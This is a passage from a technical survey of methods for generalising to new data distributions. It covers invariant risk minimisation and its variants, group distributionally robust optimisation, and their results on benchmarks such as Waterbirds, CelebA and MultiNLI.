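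Each training domain after the first removes one dimension from the space of environmental feature combinations that look stable. With 4 training domains and 100 environmental features, 97 dimensions remain. A predictor that uses only environmental features can satisfy the invariance constraint and have lower training error than the best invariant predictor. In the example, the sum alone gives an error of 0.2%.

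This threshold depends on the number of environmental features, whereas the bound that Arjovsky and colleagues proved depends on the size of the input. With too few domains, IRM's best solution is wrong. Colored MNIST and the three-variable example each have one spurious feature and two training domains, which is just enough. Photographs from four hospitals or countries probably differ in more than three ways, so four domains would be too few.

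### Neural networks far from the training data

When $f$ is nonlinear, even a large number of domains may not be enough. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves this by constructing a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and all the features, as ERM would, elsewhere. An input counts as near the training data if its environmental features fall inside a ball centred on their average for some class in some training domain.

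With 100 environmental features and a noise variance of 1, a typical example lies about 10 units from its class average. Balls with a radius of about 14 leave out fewer than four in a million training examples. The predictor therefore matches the best invariant predictor on almost all the training data, and its IRMv1 penalty is close to zero. It has a lower loss on the few remaining examples, so it may even achieve a lower objective value than the invariant predictor.

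Suppose the class averages in a new domain lie 15 units from every training average, a shift of 1.5 noise standard deviations per feature. A typical example there is about 18 units from the nearest centre, so nearly all the examples fall outside the balls, and the predictor classifies them as ERM would. If the relation between the environmental features and the label has reversed strongly enough, the error is about 97% or more.

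The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and scores almost perfectly on the objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the representation can in effect memorise them. It would not work on Colored MNIST, where every combination of digit and colour occurs in both training domains. It would also fail if the training domains covered the whole range of possible domains, but then ERM or DRO should do just as well.

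### From the training domains to all domains

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* also examines when a relation that holds in the training domains must hold in all domains. It considers domains that vary with a parameter $\theta$, such as the proportion of images with mismatched colours. If we assume only that the distribution changes continuously with $\theta$, training on every value between 0 and 1/4 may provide no information about higher values, because the distribution can start to change in a new way at 1/4.

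Invariance carries over more readily if every probability is an analytic function of $\theta$, so its values on any short interval determine it everywhere. If inputs and labels also take finitely many values, almost any two training domains are enough for the original IRM constraint to carry over to new ones. For continuous inputs, as in the model with environmental features, the proof requires a continuous range of training domains.

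Even if the training domains reveal every invariance, IRM may choose the wrong invariant predictor. In one example from the paper, two features each take the values −1, 0 and 1, and the expected label given either feature is 0.3 times that feature's value in every domain. No invariant predictor uses both. Predicting from the first feature gives a loss of 0.47 in every domain. The loss from the second varies between 0.455 and 0.5, because that feature is zero more often in some domains than in others and a zero provides no information about the label. If the second feature is rarely zero in the training domains, IRM chooses it, although the first has the lower worst-case loss.

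Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, proved that IRM does minimise the worst-case loss under conditions that exclude this example. They let the possible domains include every distribution in which the label depends on a set of stable features in a fixed way. A relation that survives such a wide range of changes can only involve the stable features. Their proof doesn't assume linear relations or normal distributions, but it has other requirements:

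- Every relation that is invariant in the training domains is invariant in all domains.
- The training domains together cover all values of the stable features.
- The representation has more dimensions than there are stable features.
- In regression, the distribution of the label changes continuously with the stable features. In classification, at least two labels are possible for every value of them.

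A developer can easily make the representation large enough. It is harder to ensure that invariances across the training domains hold in every domain, and Toyota and Fukumizu leave open what would guarantee this in their general setting. The theorem's requirement for classification also excludes cases where an animal's shape leaves no doubt about its label. So the theorem supports choosing the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss, provided the training domains are already diverse enough. It covers only the exact IRM problem, not IRMv1.

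### What the gradient penalty lets through

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows the gap between IRMv1 and the original constraint using a version of Colored MNIST with two bits of input. The digit does not match the label in 10% of examples in every domain. The colour does not match the label in 20% and 25% of examples in the two training domains, and in 90% of examples in the test domain.

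Every predictor in the table except the last predicts the label that the digit indicates, so these all have the same accuracy. They differ in confidence, which is the size of the output on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss is half the squared error.

| Method | Output when digit and colour agree | Output when they disagree | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
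| IRM, original constraint | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, zero-gradient constraint | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As its penalty weight grows, IRMv1 approaches the zero-gradient constraint, which here leads to a predictor that depends on colour even more than ERM's does. The original constraint rules out this predictor because, when digit and colour disagree, the ideal output is 0.38 in the first training domain and 0.50 in the second, so no single output is right for both. The zero-gradient constraint allows it because the errors only have to cancel on average within each domain. They cancel exactly, since the predictor is slightly overconfident in the common case where digit and colour agree and underconfident in the rarer case where they disagree.

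They also cancel at every other rate of colour disagreement, so adding more domains would never make the constraint reject this predictor. IRM then selects by training loss, which gives the wrong predictor whenever the colour disagrees with the label less than about 28% of the time on average in training. The failure was milder in experiments with actual images and neural networks, where IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss.

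Limited data is another problem because the rates in a finite dataset differ slightly from the true ones by chance, so an exactly invariant predictor may no longer exist. In another two-bit example with three training domains, shifting the rates by at most half a percentage point left only one invariant predictor, which always outputs zero. A very large penalty weight is therefore risky, and a developer can safely increase it only as the dataset grows.

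Large networks can also satisfy the penalty without learning anything invariant. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) proves that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in each domain is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. A network that relies on the background and memorises the exceptions can therefore bring both its training loss and the penalty close to zero.

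### Other ways to enforce invariance

V-REx, introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, penalises differences in loss between domains instead of gradients:

$$\min_f\;\sum_e R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_e\big(R^e(f)\big)$$

The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. V-REx is a more stable alternative to minimising the worst loss over weighted combinations of the training domains, with negative weights allowed. For $m$ training domains and a minimum weight of $\lambda_{\min}$, this worst loss is

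$$(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_e R^e(f)$$

With two domains and $\lambda_{\min}=-7$, these combinations reach as far as the beach town.

In the two-bit problem, V-REx with a strong penalty finds the right predictor, because any useful predictor that depends on colour has unequal losses across the training domains. But equal losses are the wrong goal when some domains are noisier than others. In the three-variable example, the error from using the cause $X_1$ doubles from one training domain to the other, while the error from using the effect $X_2$ hardly changes, so V-REx favours the effect. The failures proved in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* also extend to V-REx.

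Another approach treats the domains as players in a game. Each domain $e$ has its own classifier $w^e$, and the model predicts with the average of all $m$ classifiers. Each player adjusts its classifier to minimise the loss of that average in its own domain:

$$w^e\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^e\Big(\tfrac{1}{m}\big(\bar w+\sum_{q\neq e}w^q\big)\circ\Phi\Big)\quad\text{for all }e$$

A solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own classifier. If the players can choose any classifier, each can set the average to any classifier, so at equilibrium the average must be optimal in every domain, which is IRM's original constraint. With unrestricted classifiers, the game is therefore a different way to search for the same set of invariant predictors.

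Huh and Baidya, in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, propose a different constraint. For squared error and an output $o$, the zero-gradient condition is $\mathbb{E}_e[oy]=\mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$. Both sides can change from one domain to the next, so the condition doesn't force anything to be equal across domains. Their alternative, MRI, requires the average output for a given label to be the same in every domain, whereas IRM requires this of the expected label for a given output. The practical version is

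$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[oy]=\mathbb{E}_{e_2}[oy]\quad\text{for all training domains }e_1,e_2$$

For linear models and squared error, MRI has a single best solution, while IRMv1 can have several separate ones. In Huh and Baidya's two-feature example, gradient descent on IRMv1 usually ended at a wrong solution, while MRI always reached the right one. They also proved that MRI removes all spurious features in linear problems with more training domains than spurious features. In the two-bit problem, MRI forces the output to be the same whether or not the colour agrees with the digit.

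However, the proof assumes that the average product of each stable feature and the label is the same in every domain. In the three-variable example, this product is 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so MRI rejects the rule that uses $X_1$ alone. IRMv1 finds the right answer in that example but fails in the two-bit problem, while V-REx and MRI do the reverse. A developer would have to know which kind of problem they have to choose between these methods.

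Other researchers keep the gradient penalty and let training set its weight. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, use the objective

$$\min_\Phi\max_\Psi\Big\{\mathbb{E}_w[R(w\circ\Phi)]+\lambda(\Psi,\Phi)\big(\mathbb{E}_w[|\nabla_wR(w\circ\Phi)|]\big)^2\Big\}$$

One set of parameters, $\Psi$, learns to increase the penalty, while the representation $\Phi$ learns to reduce the total. This did better than a fixed weight in most of their experiments. They attribute the fixed-weight method's failures partly to training domains that were not diverse enough, which adjusting the weight cannot fix.

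### How different the training domains must be

Yoshida and Slavakis try to increase diversity without collecting more data. They compute the squared gradient for each example, then average it within each domain. The resulting penalty can be extrapolated with negative weights, just as a loss can. One version of their method uses the worst extrapolated penalty, and another adds the variance of the penalty across domains.

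The test problem had five causes and five effects of the label, and the correct weight on each cause was 1. With two clearly different training domains, extrapolating to the worst case reduced the mean squared error of these weights from 0.80 to 0.22. With two more similar domains, the error fell only from 1.42 to 1.01, which is no better than setting all the weights to zero (an error of 1). Extrapolation can exaggerate a difference between domains, but only helps if that difference is large enough to begin with.

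The gains on images were smaller. On Colored MNIST, the variance version raised IRMv1's test accuracy from 64.7% to 68.1%. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it raised accuracy from 75.5% to 75.9%, still below ERM's 76.7%.

Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, varied how much the training domains differed. In one training domain of Colored MNIST, they raised the rate at which the colour disagrees with the label from 20% to 50% and left the other domains unchanged.

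| Method | Test accuracy, training rates 10% and 20% | Test accuracy, training rates 10% and 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 28.3% | 49.5% |
| IRM | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| V-REx | 28.0% | 49.4% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 64.5% | 64.5% |

A larger difference between the training domains helped every method that saw colours, IRM most of all. IRM scored 15.2%, far below the 66.9% that Arjovsky and colleagues obtained with the same training rates, which is another sign that the method depends heavily on tuning.

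Zheng and Teng conclude that large shifts between training domains are what make invariant prediction possible. Their experiments do not fully isolate this effect, because the wider shift also makes colour less useful. At rates of 10% and 50%, colour predicts the label only 70% of the time in the pooled data, less often than the digit does, so even ERM should favour the digit. Their regression experiment has the same limitation, since the domains they added had noisier spurious features. Their theorems add little support, because they are stated as bounds on the error of any estimator, including one that ignores the data.

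### Relations that only some domains share

Adding domains can also leave fewer relations that hold in all of them. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, studied this trade-off for methods that align features across domains. These methods require the features $Z$ to have the same distribution given the label in every domain, a condition related to MRI's but stricter. Exact alignment across ten domains therefore discards a cue that is reliable in only nine of them. Nguyen and colleagues proved that when alignment is exact, adding domains never increases the information that the best features carry about the label.

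The MESSI method divides the work among several small networks, called experts. For each input, a router sets how much each expert contributes to the prediction. Training aligns an expert's features mainly across the domains it serves, so an expert can retain a cue that is stable in only some domains.

One experiment tested the effect of adding domains on digits that vary in rotation and colour, keeping the total number of training examples fixed. CORAL, a method that aligns features across all domains, reached a peak accuracy of 72.0% and fell to 69.4% with the largest number of domains. MESSI fell from 75.3% to 73.5%. Adding domains also left fewer examples in each, which could explain part of the decline. But CORAL's decline grew to 7.9 points when its alignment penalty was 500 times as strong, so the alignment itself probably caused much of it.

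An experiment on PACS supports the same explanation. A mixture of experts with no alignment was 89.1% accurate. Aligning all the domains reduced this to 87.1%, while MESSI's selective alignment raised it to 90.9%. Nguyen and colleagues did not include IRM in these comparisons, and the size of the effect may be different for IRM because it uses a different constraint. MESSI also depends on the router sending inputs from a new domain to suitable experts, which is less likely when the new domain resembles none of the training domains.

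## How group distributionally robust optimisation works

IRM and its relatives look for a relation that holds in every training domain. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) skips this search and minimises the expected loss on the worst distribution in an uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ that the developer chooses:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)\big]$$

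Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only the training distribution, the objective is the same as ERM's. Too wide a set lowers the model's performance, so the main decision in applying DRO is which distributions to include.

### Balls around the training data

Many DRO methods use a ball, the set of all distributions within a fixed distance of the training data. Some measure that distance with an f-divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to the same examples. As Jo, Kim and Chae (2025) explain in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, an f-divergence ball around a finite training set contains only distributions that reweight the training examples.

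Reweighting individual examples also allows implausible worst cases. The photographs with the highest loss may be mislabelled, blurred or odd. The worst distribution in the ball concentrates on them, although no real deployment would produce such a mixture.

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) proves that, for classification, DRO over an f-divergence ball gives the classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, so it may not change the result of ordinary training. For example, if the uncertainty set lets each example count up to five times as much, a classifier that gets 4% of the training distribution wrong has a worst-case error of 20%, and one that gets 6% wrong has a worst-case error of 30%. The classifier with the lowest ordinary error therefore also has the lowest worst-case error.

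The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the training examples would have to move to turn their distribution into another. A Wasserstein ball can therefore contain distributions with inputs absent from the training data. But if the distance is measured in pixels, a ball wide enough to include images with the pasture replaced by a beach would also include many images that no camera would produce.

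### Mixtures of known groups

Group DRO uses what the developer already knows about spurious features. For $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$, its uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_gP_g\;:\;q_g\ge 0,\;\sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g=1\Big\}$$

This set can include distributions far from the training distribution, but they differ from it only in how much weight each group gets. With four groups, three numbers determine the mixture. An unusual photograph can gain weight only if the rest of its group does too.

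*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies group distributionally robust optimisation to patients grouped by which combination of medical tests they have had. The proportions of these groups in the training data reflect which tests doctors ordered at the time, and the proportions among later patients can differ as clinical practice changes.

The worst mixture is always a single group. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. If three groups have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, an equal mixture has a loss of 0.7, and the highest possible loss is 1.4, with all the weight on the third group. The objective therefore simplifies to

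$$\min_\theta\;\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

where $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Setting the minimum weight to zero in the worst-case formula from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gives the same objective.

This objective does not depend on the proportions of the groups in the training data. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. They contribute about 1% of the terms in ERM's average, but they determine the whole group DRO objective whenever their average loss is the highest. The developer needs a group label for every training example, though some later methods need fewer. The trained model can make predictions on new inputs without group labels.

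### The training algorithm

A direct approach would find the worst group at each step and train only on that group. Oren and colleagues used a similar rule in earlier work on language models, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for every group and changes the weights gradually. If the losses of all groups are known, one round has two steps:

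1. Multiply each weight by $\exp(\eta_q L_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one.
2. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss $\sum_g q_gL_g(\theta)$.

With losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.4, equal starting weights and a step size of 0.5, the first step goes as follows.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 | $e^{0.1}=1.11$ | 0.25 |
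| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | $e^{0.25}=1.28$ | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.33 | $e^{0.7}=2.01$ | 0.46 |

If the losses stayed the same, the third group's weight would rise to 0.59 after a second round and 0.99 after ten. In practice, the gradient steps reduce the third group's loss, so its weight grows more slowly and another group may overtake it. If the process converges, the groups that keep their weight have the same loss, and groups with a lower loss have weights close to zero.

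Computing every group's loss before each step would be slow on a large dataset. The practical version instead picks a group at random, with equal probability, and then draws an example from it. It updates only that group's weight and multiplies the gradient step by the new weight. The procedure takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

Sagawa and colleagues proved that, for convex losses, the expected gap between the worst-group loss and its lowest possible value shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps. Halving the guaranteed gap therefore takes four times as many steps. The proof does not cover neural networks because it assumes convexity.

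The step size for the weights has to be chosen carefully when groups are small. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes training on lung scans in which one group, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training examples. With a high step size on small datasets, nearly all the weight can collapse onto one hard group. Adding a term that pulls the weights back towards equality counters this.

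### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three datasets, which later researchers adopted as standard benchmarks.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
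| MultiNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Negation word present or absent | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation |

In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. The test set divides each type equally between the two backgrounds, so that the rare groups contain enough images to measure accuracy on them. CelebA contains portraits of celebrities. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The people who wrote the contradictions often used words such as "never" and "nothing", so a model can learn to predict a contradiction from these words even where there is none.

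The researchers started from pretrained networks, ResNet50 for images and BERT for text, and trained each with ERM and with group DRO. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test data.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
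| CelebA | Strong penalty on weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, group DRO performed almost the same as ERM on CelebA and MultiNLI. It did much better than ERM on all three datasets when training used stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely.

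### When the network fits every training example

Under standard training, both ERM and group DRO classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly, with training losses close to zero. If every example has zero loss, every group does too, so a network that is optimal for ERM is also optimal for group DRO. The network's errors on waterbirds on land appear only in test images, which do not affect the training objective.

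*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved that changing the weights during training does not avoid this problem. In a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples, each gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights change the size of these multiples, but not the directions in which the parameters can move. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable from the starting point fits every example exactly. ERM, fixed weights and group DRO must all end there if their training loss goes to zero. In a test with five images of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, all three methods converged to the same parameters.

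Zhai and colleagues proved that, for regression with neural networks, the predictions of the different methods become nearly identical as the network's width grows. *Contextures* (2025) restates the conclusion that such reweighting cannot improve on ERM. However, the theory assumes a linear or extremely wide model and very long training.

Those assumptions matter on Waterbirds, where unregularised group DRO reached 76.9% against 60.0% for ERM, although both networks classified every training image correctly. Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly without extra regularisation, but the 17-point gap is much larger than the test set's sampling error of about 2 points. One possible explanation is that many different networks fit the training images, and the weights early in training influenced which one training reached.

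Strong regularisation restores group DRO's advantage over ERM more reliably. Sagawa and colleagues increased the penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters 10,000-fold for Waterbirds and 1,000-fold for CelebA. The networks could then no longer fit every training image, so the objective determined which images they got wrong. On Waterbirds, the ERM network classified 97.6% of the training images correctly overall but only 35.7% in its worst group, while the group DRO network classified 97.5% correctly in its worst group. Most of this advantage carried over to new images because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

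Early stopping works in a similar way. The image networks went through the training data once, instead of 300 times for Waterbirds and 50 times for CelebA, so they had little opportunity to memorise the exceptions. For MultiNLI, early stopping helped but a stronger penalty did not.

According to another of Zhai and colleagues' theorems, the choice of weights matters only if the penalty noticeably worsens the fit to the training data. In regression, if the regularised model can still bring its training error below some small $\epsilon$, its predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

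*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) argues that regularisation helps because a model that cannot memorise the minority examples has to rely on causal features. This is plausible for birds and backgrounds, but the accuracies show only that the model learned something that generalises to other examples from the same groups.

### Comparing with the best version of ERM

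Comparing group DRO and ERM under identical settings exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, because the settings that help it can harm ERM. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO leads by 63 points (84.6% against 21.3%). The lead is 25 points against ERM with standard training, which reached 60.0%.

Sagawa and colleagues also tuned each method separately, choosing the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. The methods included upweighting, a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often throughout training.

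| Dataset | Worst group: ERM | Worst group: upweighting | Worst group: group DRO | Average: ERM | Average: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 97.0% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 94.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Compared with the best version of ERM, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4 points. On the two image datasets, upweighting alone provided most of the gain in worst-group accuracy but remained 3 to 6 points behind group DRO, with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points on each accuracy. On MultiNLI, upweighting did slightly worse than ERM because the network overemphasised the rare group and did badly on others.

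The tuning itself used group information. The Waterbirds validation set was balanced in the same way as the test set, and Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be noisier with a validation set as skewed as the training data. A random 1% sample of a small dataset may contain only a few waterbirds on land.

They also tested imperfect group labels on CelebA, replacing gender with whether the person wore lipstick and four irrelevant attributes such as smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with correct labels and 37.8% for ERM under the same penalty. A closely related attribute therefore gave most of the gain, but the developer still had to suspect something connected with gender.

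### Adjusting for group size

Equal training losses do not guarantee equal test losses, because a network overfits small groups more. In the Waterbirds network trained by group DRO with a strong penalty, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data in the smallest group but by only 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that depends on the number of examples $n_g$ in each group:

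$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\Big\{L_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

The constant $C$ controls the size of the adjustment. At $C=2$, the best value found for Waterbirds, the adjustment is 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for a group of 3,500. The small group's training loss therefore has to be about 0.23 lower than the large group's for their adjusted losses to be equal.

The adjustment increased worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. An adjustment that is too large raises accuracy on the small groups but lowers it on the large ones, as happened on Waterbirds with $C=4$. The same term would have no effect in ERM, because adding a constant to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

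### Is worst-case training only reweighting?

Arjovsky and colleagues object that worst-case training cannot find an invariance because it is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the domains. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives a short proof of the result behind this objection. At the model with the lowest worst-case loss, no small change to the parameters can reduce the loss in every domain to first order, since that would also reduce the largest loss. Some weighted average of the gradients of the domain losses, with non-negative weights, must therefore be zero, which makes the model a stationary point of the same weighted average of the losses.

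The three-variable example, in which $X_1$ causes the label and $X_2$ is its effect, shows the consequence. The rule $aX_1+bX_2$ has an expected squared error of

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big]+b^2$$

in a domain with variance $\sigma^2$. Weighting the two training domains replaces $\sigma^2$ by a weighted average between 10 and 20. The best weight on $X_2$ is then between 0.91 and 0.95, whatever the weights. Since the error of any rule is at least as high at variance 20 as at variance 10, worst-case training simply picks the best rule for variance 20. This puts 0.95 on $X_2$, slightly more than ERM's 0.94. The invariant rule, which ignores $X_2$, is out of reach.

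The result of group DRO depends on how the developer divides the data into groups. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than the digit does in any mixture of the two training domains, but an equal mixture of the four groups defined by label and colour removes the correlation between colour and label. Jo and colleagues report that group DRO with groups defined this way had a worst-group accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 3.4% for ERM and a maximum of 75% for any invariant model.

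So reweighting can stop a model from relying on a spurious feature if the feature does not predict the label in some mixture of the groups. However, the developer has to indicate which feature is spurious through the group labels, because group DRO does not discover this itself.

The equivalence with reweighting is also looser for neural networks than for convex models. Słowik and Bottou illustrate this with two losses that depend on a single parameter $w$:

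$$C_1(w)=\tanh(1+w)+\epsilon w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=\tanh(1-w)+\epsilon w^2$$

For a very small $\epsilon$, the larger of the two losses is lowest at $w=0$, where both are 0.76. Their average peaks there, with zero gradient, and falls to about 0.12 at $w=2$, so gradient descent on the average would move away from $w=0$. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample in which no choice of group weights leads to the model with the lowest worst-case loss.

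In practice, group DRO gains little from this gap, because its algorithm also takes gradient steps on a weighted average. Słowik and Bottou show that this kind of algorithm fails to reach worst-case solutions that are not minima of the corresponding average, though they expect such solutions to be rare in large networks. Group DRO is therefore mainly a way of finding good weights during training. This can still be valuable, since weights based on group size alone did worse than ERM on MultiNLI.

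### Groups that are harder than others

Group DRO minimises the largest group loss, so one noisy group can dominate training. If one hospital has a faulty scanner, for example, training can greatly reduce accuracy at every other hospital for a tiny improvement at that one.

Słowik and Bottou recommend subtracting a baseline $r_g$ from each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\big(L_g(\theta)-r_g\big)$$

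A natural baseline for each group is the lowest loss that a model of the same type can reach when trained for that group alone. The objective then minimises the largest increase in loss that sharing a model causes for any group. No shared model of the same type can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone, so if the separate model's loss for the faulty scanner is unacceptable, the developer needs better data or a different type of model.

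The baselines do not determine which result is fair. Słowik and Bottou prove that every local minimum of a weighted average is also a local minimum of the worst-case problem for some choice of baselines. In one of their examples, a linear classifier trained with ERM correctly classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. DRO without baselines changed these figures to 83% and 82%. Whether the minority's gain justifies the majority's loss depends on what the system is for.

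### More than one classifier

Group DRO trains a single classifier for all groups, which can be restrictive if the best rule differs between them. Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, propose a method called MEDRO that gives each of the $m$ groups or domains its own final layer, or expert, on top of shared features. If $R_{i,j}$ is the loss of expert $i$ on data from group $j$, the objective is

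$$\min_\theta\;\Big[\sum_{i}R_{i,i}(\theta)+\gamma\max_{i,j}R_{i,j}(\theta)\Big]$$

The first term trains each expert on its own group. The second, with strength $\gamma$, penalises the worst of all pairings of an expert with a group, of which there are 16 for four groups. For a new input whose group is unknown, the model averages the experts' outputs or uses a small additional network to weight them.

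The added pairings test more classifiers on the same training groups but add no new kind of data, although Jeong and colleagues describe this as a larger uncertainty set.

On SubpopBench, a collection of datasets for subpopulation shift, group DRO averaged 67.4% worst-group accuracy over eight tasks, and MEDRO averaged 69.5%. Giving group DRO several final layers but keeping its usual objective raised its average only to 67.8%, so most of the improvement came from MEDRO's new objective. MEDRO's advantage over simpler methods was small, since fixed reweighting reached 68.7%.

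MEDRO also did much better than group DRO on two tasks with unseen domains, but its lead over ERM was smaller. On tumour slides from a new hospital, MEDRO scored 87.8% and group DRO 68.4%. ERM scored 70.8% when trained from scratch and 84.2% when pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On wildlife photographs from new camera locations, MEDRO's macro F1, a score that gives rare and common species equal weight, was 31.5, within the margin of error of ERM's 31.0.

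### Changes within a group

Group DRO assumes that each group looks the same in training and in use. This is a strong assumption for a group with 56 examples, which may not represent the full variety of waterbirds on land. Jo and colleagues therefore combine group mixtures with a small Wasserstein ball around each group:

$$\mathcal{Q}=\Big\{\sum_g q_gQ_g\;:\;W_\infty(Q_g,P_g)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big\}$$

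The weights $q_g$ are again non-negative and sum to one. Each example keeps its label, and the distance $W_\infty$ limits how far it can move. The overall scale of the radii is set by $\epsilon$, and smaller groups get larger balls, so a group of 56 examples has a radius about eight times that of a group of 3,500. Jo and colleagues measure distance between the features computed just before the network's final layer, where a small move is more likely to correspond to a meaningful change than in pixels.

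During training, the algorithm moves each example's features, within the allowed radius, in the direction that increases the loss. It then uses the increased loss to update the group weights and the network, as in ordinary group DRO.

To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the images in the smallest group between training and testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in the training data but all wore them in the test data. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards in the training data and seabirds such as gulls in the test data. In Colored MNIST, they rotated the smallest group's test images by 90 degrees.

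| Dataset | Group DRO, original test | Group DRO, changed group | New method, changed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 73.1% | 65.9% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 90.6% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| CelebA | 89.3% | 59.8% | 72.1% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. The odd rise for group DRO on Waterbirds comes from labelling errors in the original dataset, where three species of landbird are labelled "waterbird". After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO scored 94.1% on the original test, higher than on the changed one, as expected.

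On CelebA, adding glasses lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points, even though the developer had supplied the correct groups and the number of groups had not changed. The new method recovered about 12 of those points, with average accuracy about one point below group DRO's. Its worst-group accuracy was still 18 points below the 90.4% it achieved without the change. A different hospital or image style could shift the features further than glasses do, and well beyond the radius used in training.

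## Simpler ways to protect rare groups

Unlike ERM, group DRO uses group labels and minimises the loss of the worst group. Several simpler methods use some group labels without that objective, so comparing them with group DRO shows how much the objective adds.

### Balancing the groups before training

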